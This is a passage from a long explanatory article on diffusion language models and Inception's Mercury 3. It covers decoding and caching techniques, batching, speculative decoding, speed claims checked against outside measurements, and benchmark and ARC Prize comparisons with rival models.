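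Wu and colleagues also prove that the shortcut is safe when the predictions are confident enough. Suppose the software always takes the most probable token, and each of *n* predictions has a probability above 1 − ε. If (*n* + 1) × ε is at most 1, filling all *n* blanks together gives the same text as choosing the most probable combination. To meet this condition, each probability must be above about 0.67 for two tokens and above 0.9 for nine.

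A fixed threshold does not adjust to *n*, so it can let the software fill too many positions at once. If the model must replace any one customer in a queue of 20, each position should stay the same with a probability of 0.95, which clears a threshold of 0.9. The software therefore fills all 20 positions at once with the original customers, and the task fails. Kang and colleagues found no rule that was best for every task. Choosing the ideal threshold for each problem would have made LLaDA 1.5 considerably faster at the same accuracy, but the software cannot know that threshold in advance.

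Training can also raise the number of tokens per pass. In the final training stage, Google rewarded DiffusionGemma for good answers while teaching it to reach them in fewer passes. Finished tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and the average score on two hard benchmarks improved by 10 points. This is consistent with the theory, because the minimum error applies to a model that must reproduce the full variety of real text, whereas a useful answer only has to be one of the good ones. A model that has learned to prefer "New York" can fill both blanks at once, though its answers will probably be less varied.

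The gain also depends on how predictable the text is. DiffusionGemma can finish some rigidly formatted data, or a small correction to existing code, in two or three passes per block. On the same chip, its speed ranged from about 950 tokens per second on competitive programming problems to 1,866 on school mathematics.

### Reusing earlier calculations

An autoregressive model can store the keys and values of earlier tokens, but a plain diffusion model has to recompute the keys and values for the prompt and the answer in each pass. According to *Dynamic-dLLM* (Wu, Sun and colleagues), the total work grows with the cube of the length, so doubling the text multiplies the work by eight.

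Block diffusion stores the results for finished blocks to avoid recomputing them, and DiffusionGemma does the same. In models such as LLaDA, the keys and values for finished text depend on later text and keep changing, so reusing them is only an approximation.

*Fast-dLLM* provides one. Before starting a block, the software calculates and stores the keys and values for the rest of the text. It reuses them for every pass within the block, although they are slightly out of date, and recalculates everything once the block is complete. Wu and colleagues found that the keys and values are almost identical between neighbouring passes. A further version also stores the results for the blanks after the current block.

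With answers of 256 tokens on GSM8K, storage alone raised LLaDA's speed from 6.7 to 21.2 tokens per second. Adding the confidence threshold raised it to 54.4, while accuracy fell from 79.3 to 78.5 per cent. With long prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens, speed rose 27.6 times, the largest gain reported, but only from 0.7 to 19.3 tokens per second. Larger blocks need fewer updates but leave the stored values more out of date, and a block size of 32 gave the best balance.

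To be faster than an autoregressive model, a diffusion model needs both to store earlier results and to write several tokens per pass. Kim and colleagues found that storage alone cut LLaDA's running time by a factor of two to three, but at one token per pass it was still slower than an autoregressive model of similar size. Mercury 3 almost certainly stores earlier results in some form, because recalculating a context of up to a million tokens in every pass would be impractical, but Inception has not described its method.

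### Many users at once

The worked case had one user, but a busy server groups requests into a batch and runs a single pass for all of them, reading each weight only once. Batching uses the same idle capacity that diffusion does. With 40 users, the hypothetical autoregressive model could still give each up to 200 tokens per second, or 8,000 in total, unless arithmetic or reading stored keys and values became the bottleneck.

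A diffusion model uses up that capacity with far fewer users than an autoregressive model does. On the A6000, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at roughly 200 positions per pass, ignoring the stored keys and values. An autoregressive model reaches that point with 200 users, but a diffusion model that works on blocks of 32 tokens reaches it with only about six. Diffusion also does more arithmetic for the same output. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions to finish about 20 tokens, or roughly 13 positions per token, compared with one for an autoregressive model.

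In Google's tests, DiffusionGemma answered faster and produced more total output than Gemma 4 at low loads. Gemma 4 overtook it in total output at around 32 simultaneous users, though this crossover may move because Google had not yet tuned its software for large batches. Kim and colleagues saw a less favourable result on an older A100 chip, where the diffusion model's total output levelled off at about 8 users while the autoregressive model's kept growing up to 16. However, their diffusion model was at a disadvantage because it finished only one token per pass.

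Comparisons that leave out batching therefore make diffusion look faster than it would be on a busy server. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) criticises earlier studies for testing single requests or answers of a fixed length. Diffusion may still be faster on a busy server when contexts are very long, because each user's stored keys and values take time to read and a diffusion model reads them in fewer passes. Google raises this possibility for AI agents but has not tested it under realistic traffic.

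### Drafting and checking

Autoregressive models can also use idle computing capacity, through speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) explains that when there are few users, checking several tokens takes little more time than writing one, because the chip has to read the same weights either way.

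The check can preserve the large model's behaviour exactly. Suppose the small model gives "York" a probability of 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.6. If the small model drafts "York", the software accepts it with probability 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. "York" therefore appears 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of the time, which matches the large model's probability. The software always accepts a drafted word if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the words to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model did.

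The gain depends on how often the two models agree. If the large model accepts each of four drafted tokens with probability 0.8, a pass yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4 tokens on average. The 1 is the token that the checking pass always supplies itself. Google says the best current methods yield three to six tokens per pass. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on widely used serving software and found that real speedups fell well short of the theoretical maximum. The large model's checking took up most of the time.

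Multi-token prediction is a similar method, but it needs no separate model because small additional parts of the large model draft the next few tokens. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, used it with DeepSeek V3.2 on eight Nvidia B300 chips. With one drafted token per pass and about 90 per cent of drafts accepted, the speed for a single user rose from 125 to 234 tokens per second, close to the 1.9-fold gain expected at that acceptance rate.

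Speculative decoding also becomes less effective as batches grow. In *AgentSpec* (2026), a leading method called EAGLE-3 made a programming agent more than 2.5 times as fast at a batch size of one, but speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding at batch sizes above 32.

For a single user, Google's comparison favours diffusion. DiffusionGemma generates 1,456 tokens per second, while Gemma 4 generates 204, or 303 with multi-token prediction. Stronger rivals are possible, since multi-token prediction averaged only 1.4 tokens per pass here. But even at six tokens per pass, with no extra time for drafting or checking, Gemma 4 would reach only 1,224 tokens per second, though it would keep its higher scores. *d3LLM* (2026), which speeds up open diffusion models through further training, compares them with EAGLE-3, a speculative decoding method, on five datasets and reaches a result less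 favourable to diffusion. Its models narrowed the gap to speculative decoding but did not close it, because speculative decoding's checking step protects accuracy when many tokens arrive at once.

### Combining the methods

A diffusion model can also write the drafts. If it proposes "New Diego", the large autoregressive model gives "Diego" a very low probability after "New" and almost always rejects it. This check removes the errors that come from choosing tokens independently. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes Nvidia models that use one network both to draft by diffusion and to check autoregressively. This worked better than the other ways of choosing tokens from the diffusion drafts and had higher acceptance rates than earlier multi-token prediction.

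*Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (Zorel, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Inception's co-founder Aditya Grover, studies how to tune a pair of models in which a diffusion model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. Giving the diffusion model more passes makes its drafts better but slower. Relaxing the check lets more drafted tokens through, but allows the output to drift away from the large model's. For example, if the strict rule would accept 70 per cent of drafted tokens, accepting them according to an even mixture of the two models' probabilities would raise that to 85 per cent, but move the output halfway towards the draft model's.

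Researchers tested combinations of both settings, including with Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, drafting for a 32-billion-parameter autoregressive model. No single number of drafting passes was best at every level of quality. With a more lenient check, several drafting passes often gave faster output than a single pass, with similar accuracy. Inception has not said whether Mercury 3 uses a checking model.

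### Chips with faster memory

Cerebras and Groq address the memory bottleneck in hardware. Their chips keep the model's weights in on-chip memory, next to the arithmetic units, where access is much faster than from a graphics chip's separate memory. An autoregressive model can then write quickly while still producing one token per pass, so the speedup doesn't reduce its accuracy.

On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, which limits its capacity. Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor introduced in 2024 and made from an entire silicon wafer, has 44 GB of it. The 40 GB of weights in the worked case would fit but leave little room for users' keys and values. Groq's first-generation chip has about 230 MB, so the same model would need more than 170 of them. Mercury runs on ordinary Nvidia chips, which customers and cloud companies already have.

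A diffusion model could run on specialised chips too, but it would probably gain less there. It gains speed by using arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while weights load. A chip that delivers weights much faster leaves fewer of those units idle, so processing hundreds of positions at once would lengthen each pass more than it does on a graphics chip.

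## How fast is Mercury 3 in use?

Inception claims that Mercury 3 outputs tokens four to eight times faster than its rivals. Users are more likely to notice how long a usable answer takes, which also depends on the wait before the first token, the amount of reasoning and any other work the application does.

### Where the ratio comes from

The text of Inception's launch announcement gives Mercury 3's speed as 1,068 tokens per second but doesn't give its rivals' speeds. *Inception lança Mercury 3* (Rockweew, 2026), an article on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, puts GPT-6 Luna at about 130 tokens per second and Claude Haiku 5.5 at up to 240. At those speeds, Mercury 3 is 8.2 times as fast as Luna and 4.5 times as fast as Haiku, which fits the range Inception claims. According to Hiner, the claim also covers GLM-5.3 Flash, which would put that model between about 134 and 267 tokens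 per second.

It is unclear who measured the rivals' speeds. Rockweew credits the technology news site SiliconANGLE for the story but doesn't say who ran the tests. The close match suggests that Inception used the same numbers, either from its own tests or from a testing firm such as Artificial Analysis.

A commercial model's speed depends on how its owner runs it. OpenAI and Anthropic choose the chips and how many users share them, and processing more requests together usually slows the output for each user. Luna's 130 tokens per second is therefore the speed its customers get, which may be well below the model's maximum.

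Mercury's speed advantage also depends on which autoregressive model it is compared with. *Text Generation by Diffusion*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the 2025 model Mercury Coder Mini at 1,109 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100. That is about 19 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, at 59 tokens per second, but only 5.4 times as fast as Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, at 207.

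The text of the announcement leaves out the chip model, number of simultaneous users, prompt length, kind of text and reasoning setting behind Mercury 3's speed figure. The kind of text alone can change the speed a lot, as it did for DiffusionGemma.

Inception was more specific about one rival's reasoning setting in September, when it compared Mercury 2.5 with "GPT-5.6 Luna (Low)". "Low" means the model reasons only briefly. This setting should have little effect on tokens per second, but it can greatly change how many tokens the user waits for.

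### What each measure counts

Time to first token is the wait until any output arrives. It includes the journey over the internet, any queue at the server and the time the model needs to read the prompt. A reasoning model's first tokens usually belong to its reasoning, so the time to first answer token is longer. Total response time runs until the last token arrives:

total response time = initial wait + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ output speed

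In this formula, output speed covers only the time after the first token. Tokens per second is also an imperfect way to compare two models, because they may split text into tokens differently. A model whose tokens are 10 per cent longer on average produces 10 per cent more text at the same number of tokens per second.

The time to first token and the time to first answer token can differ a great deal. In September 2026, Inception advertised a time to first token of under 300 milliseconds for Mercury on its home page, *When Every Millisecond Matters*. In early December, Artificial Analysis reported an average time to first answer token of 2.09 seconds for Mercury 2.5 and 3.66 seconds for Mercury 2. Both companies could be right. If Mercury 2.5 starts after 0.3 seconds and writes 770 tokens per second, it can produce about 1,400 reasoning tokens before its answer begins at 2.09 seconds.

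The most relevant measure of speed depends on the application. In spoken conversation, the time to the first answer token matters most, and Inception has tuned Mercury Voice to shorten it. A program that needs a complete block of data has to wait for the last token. The text of Inception's launch announcement doesn't give a time to first answer token for Mercury 3.

Artificial Analysis has also changed its definition of output speed. In 2025, the firm measured speed from when the first piece of output arrived. By early December 2026, it was dividing the number of output tokens by the total request time, including the wait for the first token. It was also averaging across single requests and longer agent sessions, in which a model handles a task over many turns.

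The newer definition lowers the scores of fast models most, because it counts the initial wait. Suppose two models each wait one second before sending 1,000 tokens, one at 1,000 tokens per second and the other at 100. The first is ten times as fast under the old definition. With the wait included, it takes two seconds and scores 500, while the second takes eleven seconds and scores 91, so the ratio falls to 5.5. If Inception's figure of 1,068 tokens per second leaves out the initial wait, as company figures often do, the new definition would shrink Mercury 3's lead in the same way.

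### Inception's figures and outside measurements

Artificial Analysis has measured several earlier Mercury models, with mixed results for Inception's figures.

| Model | Inception's figure (tokens per second) | Artificial Analysis's figure (tokens per second) | Date of outside figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | over 1,000 | 1,109 | 2025 |
| Mercury Coder Small | – | 737 | 2025 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | 1,196 | early 2026 |
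| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | 338 | November 2026 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | 770 | September 2026 |
| Mercury 3 | 1,068 | none found | – |

Inception cited Artificial Analysis's tests when it introduced its first models in 2025. The speed comparison used a coding workload, according to a chart in *Introducing Mercury, the first commercial-scale diffusion large language model*. Code is often repetitive, so those speeds may not apply to ordinary prose.

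Both outside figures for Mercury 2 are uncertain. The higher one, 1,196 tokens per second, comes from the website Atoms, which attributes it to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2* page from late November 2026 lists the lower one, 338, apparently as output speed.

The change of definition could account for the whole drop. If Mercury 2 still wrote 1,196 tokens per second but took 2.1 seconds to start, a 1,000-token reply would take about three seconds and score 338 under the new definition. Heavier load or fewer chips could have the same effect. By November, Inception had deprecated Mercury 2 in favor of a newer release, and it may have moved some of its capacity to Mercury 2.5.

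Mercury 2's waiting time was also less impressive than its output speed. Artificial Analysis reported 3.64 seconds to the first answer token. The median for models at a similar price was 9.20 seconds, about two and a half times as long. The Decoder reported that at launch, Inception had put Mercury 2's speed at more than five times that of conventional models. The two ratios are not directly comparable because the comparison groups differ.

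Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* gives the model's speed as 770 tokens per second, 30 per cent below Inception's figure of 1,107. Mercury 2.5 was still the second fastest of 175 models in its class, where the median was 109. It is unclear which definition of output speed applied in September, so the shortfall may reflect the initial wait, slower generation or both. OpenRouter's listing also gives 1,107, but this is Inception's number repeated in a product description, not a separate measurement.

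Mercury 3 has no comparable outside test. Constantin wrote the day after the launch that no outside group had published one, and in early December Artificial Analysis's page for Inception still listed only Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5. If Mercury 3 fell short of its advertised speed by the same proportion as Mercury 2.5, it would run at about 743 tokens per second. That would make it 5.7 times as fast as Luna and 3.1 times as fast as Haiku, assuming the rivals' figures were accurate.

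A small test of Mercury 2.5 suggests that delays outside the model can matter even more. The software firm Recruitly ran 16 jobs on a preview version through OpenRouter around 1 September 2026, and the median time was 8.0 seconds. Rewriting a customer support reply took 3.1 seconds, and turning a web profile into structured data took 13.0 seconds.

Recruitly recorded a cost of $0.0001 for the 13-second job. At the listed price of $0.15 per million output tokens, that pays for no more than 1,000 tokens, even allowing for rounding. Generating them at the advertised speed would take under a second, so the other 12 seconds must have gone on waiting, retries or much slower generation. A preview version on another company's platform may well be slower than the finished product, but the result shows that the advertised speed can be a poor guide to how long a particular request takes.

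### From tokens to seconds

The following example assumes the reported speeds are accurate and ignores the initial wait. Each model writes 2,000 tokens, including any reasoning. An AI agent then spends two seconds using a tool, for example to load a web page or run a program, before its next step.

| | Mercury 3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output speed (tokens per second) | 1,068 | 240 | 130 |
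| Time to write 2,000 tokens | 1.9 s | 8.3 s | 15.4 s |
| Time with two seconds of tool use | 3.9 s | 10.3 s | 17.4 s |
| Time for 20 such steps | 77 s | 207 s | 348 s |

With tool use included, Mercury 3 is 4.5 times as fast as Luna, down from 8.2, and 2.7 times as fast as Haiku, down from 4.5. A faster model doesn't shorten the two seconds spent on tool use, which make up more than half of each Mercury step. Mercury still saves the user 13.5 seconds per step compared with Luna, or four and a half minutes over 20 steps.

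Shorter steps reduce the gain further. An agent that only has to choose the next button to click might write 200 tokens. With the same two seconds of tool use, the step takes 2.2 seconds with Mercury 3, 2.8 with Haiku and 3.5 with Luna. Mercury 3 completes this step only 1.6 times as fast as Luna, although its output speed has not changed.

Customers also seem to face delays beyond generation. At Octen AI, which makes search software for smart glasses, Mercury 3's median generation time was 0.9 seconds, but the median response took 2.2 seconds from end to end.

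In Inception's 2025 results, Mercury Coder Mini's output speed was 19 times that of GPT-4o Mini. On Copilot Arena, where programmers compare code suggestions from different models inside their editors, Inception reported that Mercury Coder Mini was only about four times as fast as a model in the GPT-4o family. Code suggestions are often just a line or two, so fixed delays probably made up much of the waiting time.

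### How reasoning changes the result

The 2,000 tokens in the example might be 1,500 tokens of reasoning followed by a 500-token answer. The next table keeps the answer at 500 tokens and varies the amount of reasoning, again assuming no initial wait or tool use.

| Reasoning tokens | Mercury 3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 s | 2.1 s | 3.8 s |
| 1,500 | 1.9 s | 8.3 s | 15.4 s |
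| 6,000 | 6.1 s | 27.1 s | 50.0 s |

Mercury 3 keeps its full lead only if all the models write the same number of tokens. If Mercury 3 needs 6,000 reasoning tokens for a problem that Haiku solves with 1,500, it loses most of its lead, taking 6.1 seconds against Haiku's 8.3. If Haiku can answer without reasoning, it finishes in 2.1 seconds, about a third of Mercury 3's time. Mercury 3 loses its speed advantage over Haiku once it writes about 4.5 times as many tokens as Haiku does, and over Luna at 8.2 times as many.

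The wait before the answer begins changes even more. Mercury 3 starts its answer after 1.4 seconds with 1,500 reasoning tokens and after 5.6 seconds with 6,000. A competing model that skips reasoning can start almost at once, and people can usually read along as it writes. For a short chat reply, it may therefore feel faster even if its output speed is lower.

Mercury 2.5, Mercury 3's predecessor, wrote 35 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then had ten benchmarks. The median for comparable models was 85 million, so Mercury 2.5 did not rely on unusually long reasoning. Writing those tokens in a single stream would take Mercury 2.5 about 13 hours at 770 tokens per second, compared with nine days for a model with the median token count and the median speed of 109. Mercury 2.5 would therefore be about 17 times as fast as that model on the same tasks, compared with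 seven times on output speed alone.

This is only a rough estimate, because the model with the median speed need not be the one with the median token count. A model can also use fewer tokens because it reasons too little, and so get more answers wrong. A fair comparison of Mercury 3 and its two rivals would report each model's total time and score on the same tasks, along with its reasoning settings. Inception promotes the speed and the scores, but the text of its announcement does not give the number of tokens or seconds each model needed to reach those scores.

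## Is it better than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5?

In Inception's own comparison, Mercury 3 beat both GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on eight of twelve benchmarks, Rockweew reports. Inception begins its launch announcement by stating that Mercury 3 "outperforms" the two models, but rates its quality as "on par or better" in a summary lower down. The known scores fit the more cautious wording.

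### The launch scores

Mercury 3's biggest lead over Luna came on SWE-Bench Atlas, a programming benchmark, where it scored 51.1 against 33.3 for Luna and 32.3 for Haiku. Haiku beat it 51.6 to 46.3 on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark. Mercury 3 also trailed on a long-context test, and Luna beat it by less than a point on each of two other tests. These appear to be the four tests it did not win.

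Some of these margins are too small to mean much, because a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks a model might face. DeepSWE has 113 problems, so Haiku's lead of 5.3 points is about six problems. A model that solves about half of them would typically score four or five points higher or lower on a different set of 113 similar problems. So Haiku's win could be partly luck, and Luna's two narrow wins are effectively ties.

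The 18-point lead on SWE-Bench Atlas is much harder to explain by chance. Even if the benchmark had only 100 tasks, that gap would be about two and a half times the usual random variation in the difference between two scores.

### What the programming tests ask

Judging by its name, SWE-Bench Atlas is probably related to SWE-bench. In the original SWE-bench, a model receives an open-source project's code and a description of a real problem with it, and has to change the code so that the project's automatic tests pass. Its score is the percentage of problems it solves. Rockweew does not explain how Atlas differs from the original, so it is unclear exactly which skill Mercury 3's best result measures.

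DeepSWE is better documented. The company Datacurve built it to test whether a model can add features to existing software. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, its problems are harder to diagnose than SWE-bench's and take more code to solve. They cover five programming languages.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never merged the solutions into the original projects. A model is therefore less likely to have seen the answers in training. The model works alone, without internet access, and a hand-written program checks how the software behaves. A working solution can pass even if it looks nothing like Datacurve's. On the public leaderboard, each model attempts every task four times, and the main score is the share of attempts that pass.

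Mercury 3 leads Haiku by 18.8 points on one programming test but trails it by 5.3 on the other, DeepSWE, so neither model seems better at programming overall. DeepSWE's precautions make it the better guide to how a model handles code it has never seen, which favors Haiku for that kind of work.

Leads on DeepSWE can also disappear quickly. In DeepSeek's own tests, an August update to its V4 Pro model raised the score from 12.8 to 62.7 per cent, as *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* reports. DeepSeek used the maximum reasoning setting and its own testing software, so its scores are not directly comparable with Inception's.

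### Reasoning settings and the choice of tests

DeepSWE's leaderboard lists each level of reasoning effort separately because longer reasoning usually raises scores. The text of Inception's announcement doesn't give the levels it used for Luna and Haiku. In September, the company compared Mercury 2.5 with the previous Luna at its low setting. If it used low settings again, that may account for part of Mercury 3's lead.

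Whether that would be unfair depends on the use. At the reported speeds, Mercury 3 writes tokens about eight times as fast as Luna. If an app must reply within two seconds, its developer could let Mercury 3 reason at some length but would have to keep Luna brief, so a comparison at unequal settings would match the developer's real choice. A programmer who can wait a minute for the best answer needs scores with every model at full effort.

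The program that connects a model to its tools can also change its score. The DeepSWE leaderboard runs all its current entries through the same program, mini-SWE-agent. Inception does not name the program it used in its text, so its score of 51.6 for Haiku may not match the score the model would get on the leaderboard.

Inception also chose the twelve tests, and its text does not explain the choice. If the three models were equally good and the tests were independent, Mercury 3 would beat both rivals on four of the twelve tests on average, and on eight or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Luck alone is therefore a weak explanation for its eight wins, but selection could have a larger effect. If a company ran 20 tests and published the 12 most favourable, a model no better than its two rivals would show at least eight wins about a third of the time. There is no evidence that Inception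 did this.

Hiner reports the broader claim that Mercury 3 performs better than Haiku, Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash on "agentic" benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Haiku beat Mercury 3 on DeepSWE, one of these benchmarks, so the claim can hold only for an average or for most of the agentic tests.

### An outside test

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, has tested a preview version of Mercury 3. The model's entry in ARC Prize's *Results* is dated 19 October 2026, the day of the launch. Constantin wrote a day later that no outside group had published a test, so the date may be when the model was released rather than when the result was published.

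ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The model sees a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder rules, often several at once. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the model must find out by trial and error what its moves do and how to win. The score depends on how much of each game the model completes and how efficiently it plays compared with people.

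| Model | Date in the list | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October 2026 | 88.5 | 61.8 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26 August 2026 | 91.0 | 65.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July 2026 | 90.7 | 59.6 | – |

Mercury 3 and Haiku are level on the grid puzzles, each leading by half a point on one test. Haiku did better on the games, but both models failed at them almost completely. These results are the best evidence so far that Mercury 3 belongs in the same class as Haiku, because neither company ran the tests. But the tests cover only abstract puzzles, so they are weak evidence of how the models compare at programming or customer support.

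Constantin reports that Mercury 3 beat the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash on a range of Inception's benchmarks, but GLM is ahead on both sets of ARC puzzles, by 2.5 and 4 points.

ARC Prize has no separate score for GPT-6 Luna, so its results can't show how Mercury 3 compares with that model. It gives one result for the three GPT-6 models together, 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. This is probably the score of the strongest, since the shared entry for the GPT-5.6 family is 92.5 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna alone scored 59.6. Mercury 3 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on ARC-AGI-2 and slightly behind it on ARC-AGI-1.

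Other fast models did much better on ARC-AGI-2. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2. Inception names neither as a rival in its announcement. Even if Mercury 3 beats Luna and Haiku overall, it may not be the most capable fast model.

### The 40 per cent claim for Mercury 2.5

Artificial Analysis had not scored Mercury 3 by early December, but readers can check the 40 per cent gain in intelligence that Inception reported for Mercury 2.5 over Mercury 2 against its scores for those two versions.

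Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index rates a model's ability from 0 to 100, using a weighted average of benchmark scores. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index has nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Many of the tests are long assignments. In AA-Briefcase, for example, the model works on business projects with thousands of source files and may take up to 500 turns per task. AI judges then grade the documents it produces.

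The firm uses the judges' comparisons to calculate an Elo rating, as in chess, and converts it to a score with the formula (Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000. A model rated 500 or lower scores 0, and one rated 1,000, the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, scores 0.25. AA-Briefcase counts for 15 per cent of the index, so a score of 0.25 adds 3.75 points to the model's total. Low index scores are therefore common among small models, and an index score of 12 does not mean that a model gets 12 per cent of ordinary questions right.

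Mercury 2.5 scored 12 on version 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis ranked it 91st of 175 models in its class, where the median score was 13. This is broadly consistent with Inception's statement that Mercury 2.5 was comparable to other companies' economy models.

The improvement over Mercury 2 is harder to confirm. Artificial Analysis's German and Spanish pages about Inception both give Mercury 2.5 a score of 12, but the German page gives Mercury 2 a score of 11 and the Spanish page gives it 14. Allowing for rounding, the German scores imply a rise of at most 19 per cent, and the Spanish scores imply a fall of at least 7 per cent. Neither is close to a 40 per cent increase. The two pages probably date from different times and may use different versions of the index, so the drop from 14 to 11 isn't evidence about Mercury 2 itself.

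The tests in the index change often. In version 4.0, Artificial Analysis moved from knowledge tests that the best models had nearly mastered to harder business tasks, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* explains. Between versions 4.3.2 and 5.0.1, the firm dropped several tests, including one on long-context reasoning, and added others, such as FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to open-source software.

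Inception's figure probably comes from a different measure, which the company does not name in its text. OpenRouter's listing for Mercury 2.5 describes the gain as a "10+ point jump". For a gain of ten points or more to be a 40 per cent rise, Mercury 2 must have scored about 25 or higher, and Mercury 2.5 at least 35. Those scores are far above the 11 to 14 points on Artificial Analysis's pages, so Inception may have used an older version of the index or other tests.

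Percentage gains on a benchmark also depend heavily on how it is scored. GDP.pdf, one of the tests in the index, consists of questions about long professional documents and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 5.5 per cent of the tasks. At 90 per cent, it would pass about 25 per cent. Raising the share of criteria met by one-eighth would therefore more than quadruple the share of tasks passed.

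Mercury 2.5 has a further disadvantage on GDP.pdf because it accepts only text. Models that can read images also receive pictures of the pages, which can help with charts and layouts.

The difference may also come from how Inception trained the model. The company says it decided what to improve based on customers' feedback and failures in their applications. Those customers mostly use Mercury for quick jobs, such as rewriting search queries or answering telephone calls. Mercury 2.5 may have improved considerably at these but hardly at all on projects that take hundreds of steps. The 40 per cent figure may well be accurate for Inception's tests, but Artificial Analysis's results do not show a gain of that size on harder work.

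By early December, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5.0.2 of its index, and its page for Inception showed no score for either Mercury 3 or Mercury 2.5. A Mercury 3 score on this version would not be comparable with Mercury 2.5's earlier score of 12, but comparing it with Luna's and Haiku's scores on the same version would show whether Mercury 3 is better than them more reliably than anything published so far. Artificial Analysis lets every reasoning model write as many tokens as its developer allows, and it publishes its instructions and scoring rules.

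### What a window of one million tokens promises

Mercury 3's context window is almost four times as large as Mercury 2.5's. The window's size limits how much text the model can accept, but does not measure how well the model uses that text.

Finding one fact in a long text is much easier than combining facts from different parts of it. Suppose a company submits a 600-page contract with all its amendments and asks when it was signed. The model can get the date from one sentence. But if the company asks whether the supplier may still raise its prices, the model may have to find and combine the original clause, an amendment that replaced it, and a later amendment that restored part of it. A model can reliably answer the first kind of question and still often fail at the second, and irrelevant pages in between tend to make mistakes more likely.

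The only long-context result available for Mercury 3 is a loss in Inception's own comparison. Rockweew does not give the test's name, the scores or the length of the texts, so it is unclear how large the weakness is or whether the texts were close to a million tokens long.

Many tasks with long documents don't need a million tokens. The 100 tasks in GDP.pdf draw on 4,592 pages, an average of 46 per task. At 500 words a page, the average task's documents come to about 31,000 tokens, or 3 per cent of Mercury 3's window.

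The extra room is more useful to agents, which collect text as they work. If an agent reads web pages of 8,000 tokens each, Mercury 2.5's window is full after 32 pages, and the agent has to delete or summarise some of them. Mercury 3 has room for about 125 pages. The larger window prevents the agent from losing a detail it needs later, provided the model can still find it among everything else.

### The distance to the strongest models

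Hiner describes Mercury 3 as matching low- and mid-tier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The ARC results support this only for the low-tier models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-tier model, scores well above Mercury 3 on all three tests, and the leading models score even higher.

| Model | Date in the list | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (Astra and Sol) | 17 November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
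| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October 2026 | 88.5 | 61.8 | 0.17 |

The gap between Mercury 3 and the best models looks small on ARC-AGI-1 because the best models have reached what seems to be the test's ceiling. On ARC-AGI-2, Mercury 3 fails 38.2 per cent of the test, about nine times as much as GPT-6.2. Mercury 3 makes almost no progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games, while the three leading models score between 97 and 100 per cent.

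The leading models only recently began to do well at the games. In July, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent and the GPT-5.6 family at 7.78. The GPT-6 family reached 99.95 at the start of September, nearly seven weeks before Mercury 3 came out. The gap on the grid puzzles is older. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in June, 27 points more than Mercury 3 scored four months later.

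## Do diffusion language models keep improving as they grow?

In June 2025, Khanna and colleagues wrote that scaling diffusion to the size of modern language models without losing performance was an open challenge. Sixteen months later, Inception announced that Mercury 3 had met it. The company says it has scaled Mercury "more than 40x in total parameters" since Mercury 1, tripled its intelligence on a range of standard benchmarks, and kept it just as fast. Inception concludes that "the scaling laws that drove progress in autoregressive models hold for diffusion too".

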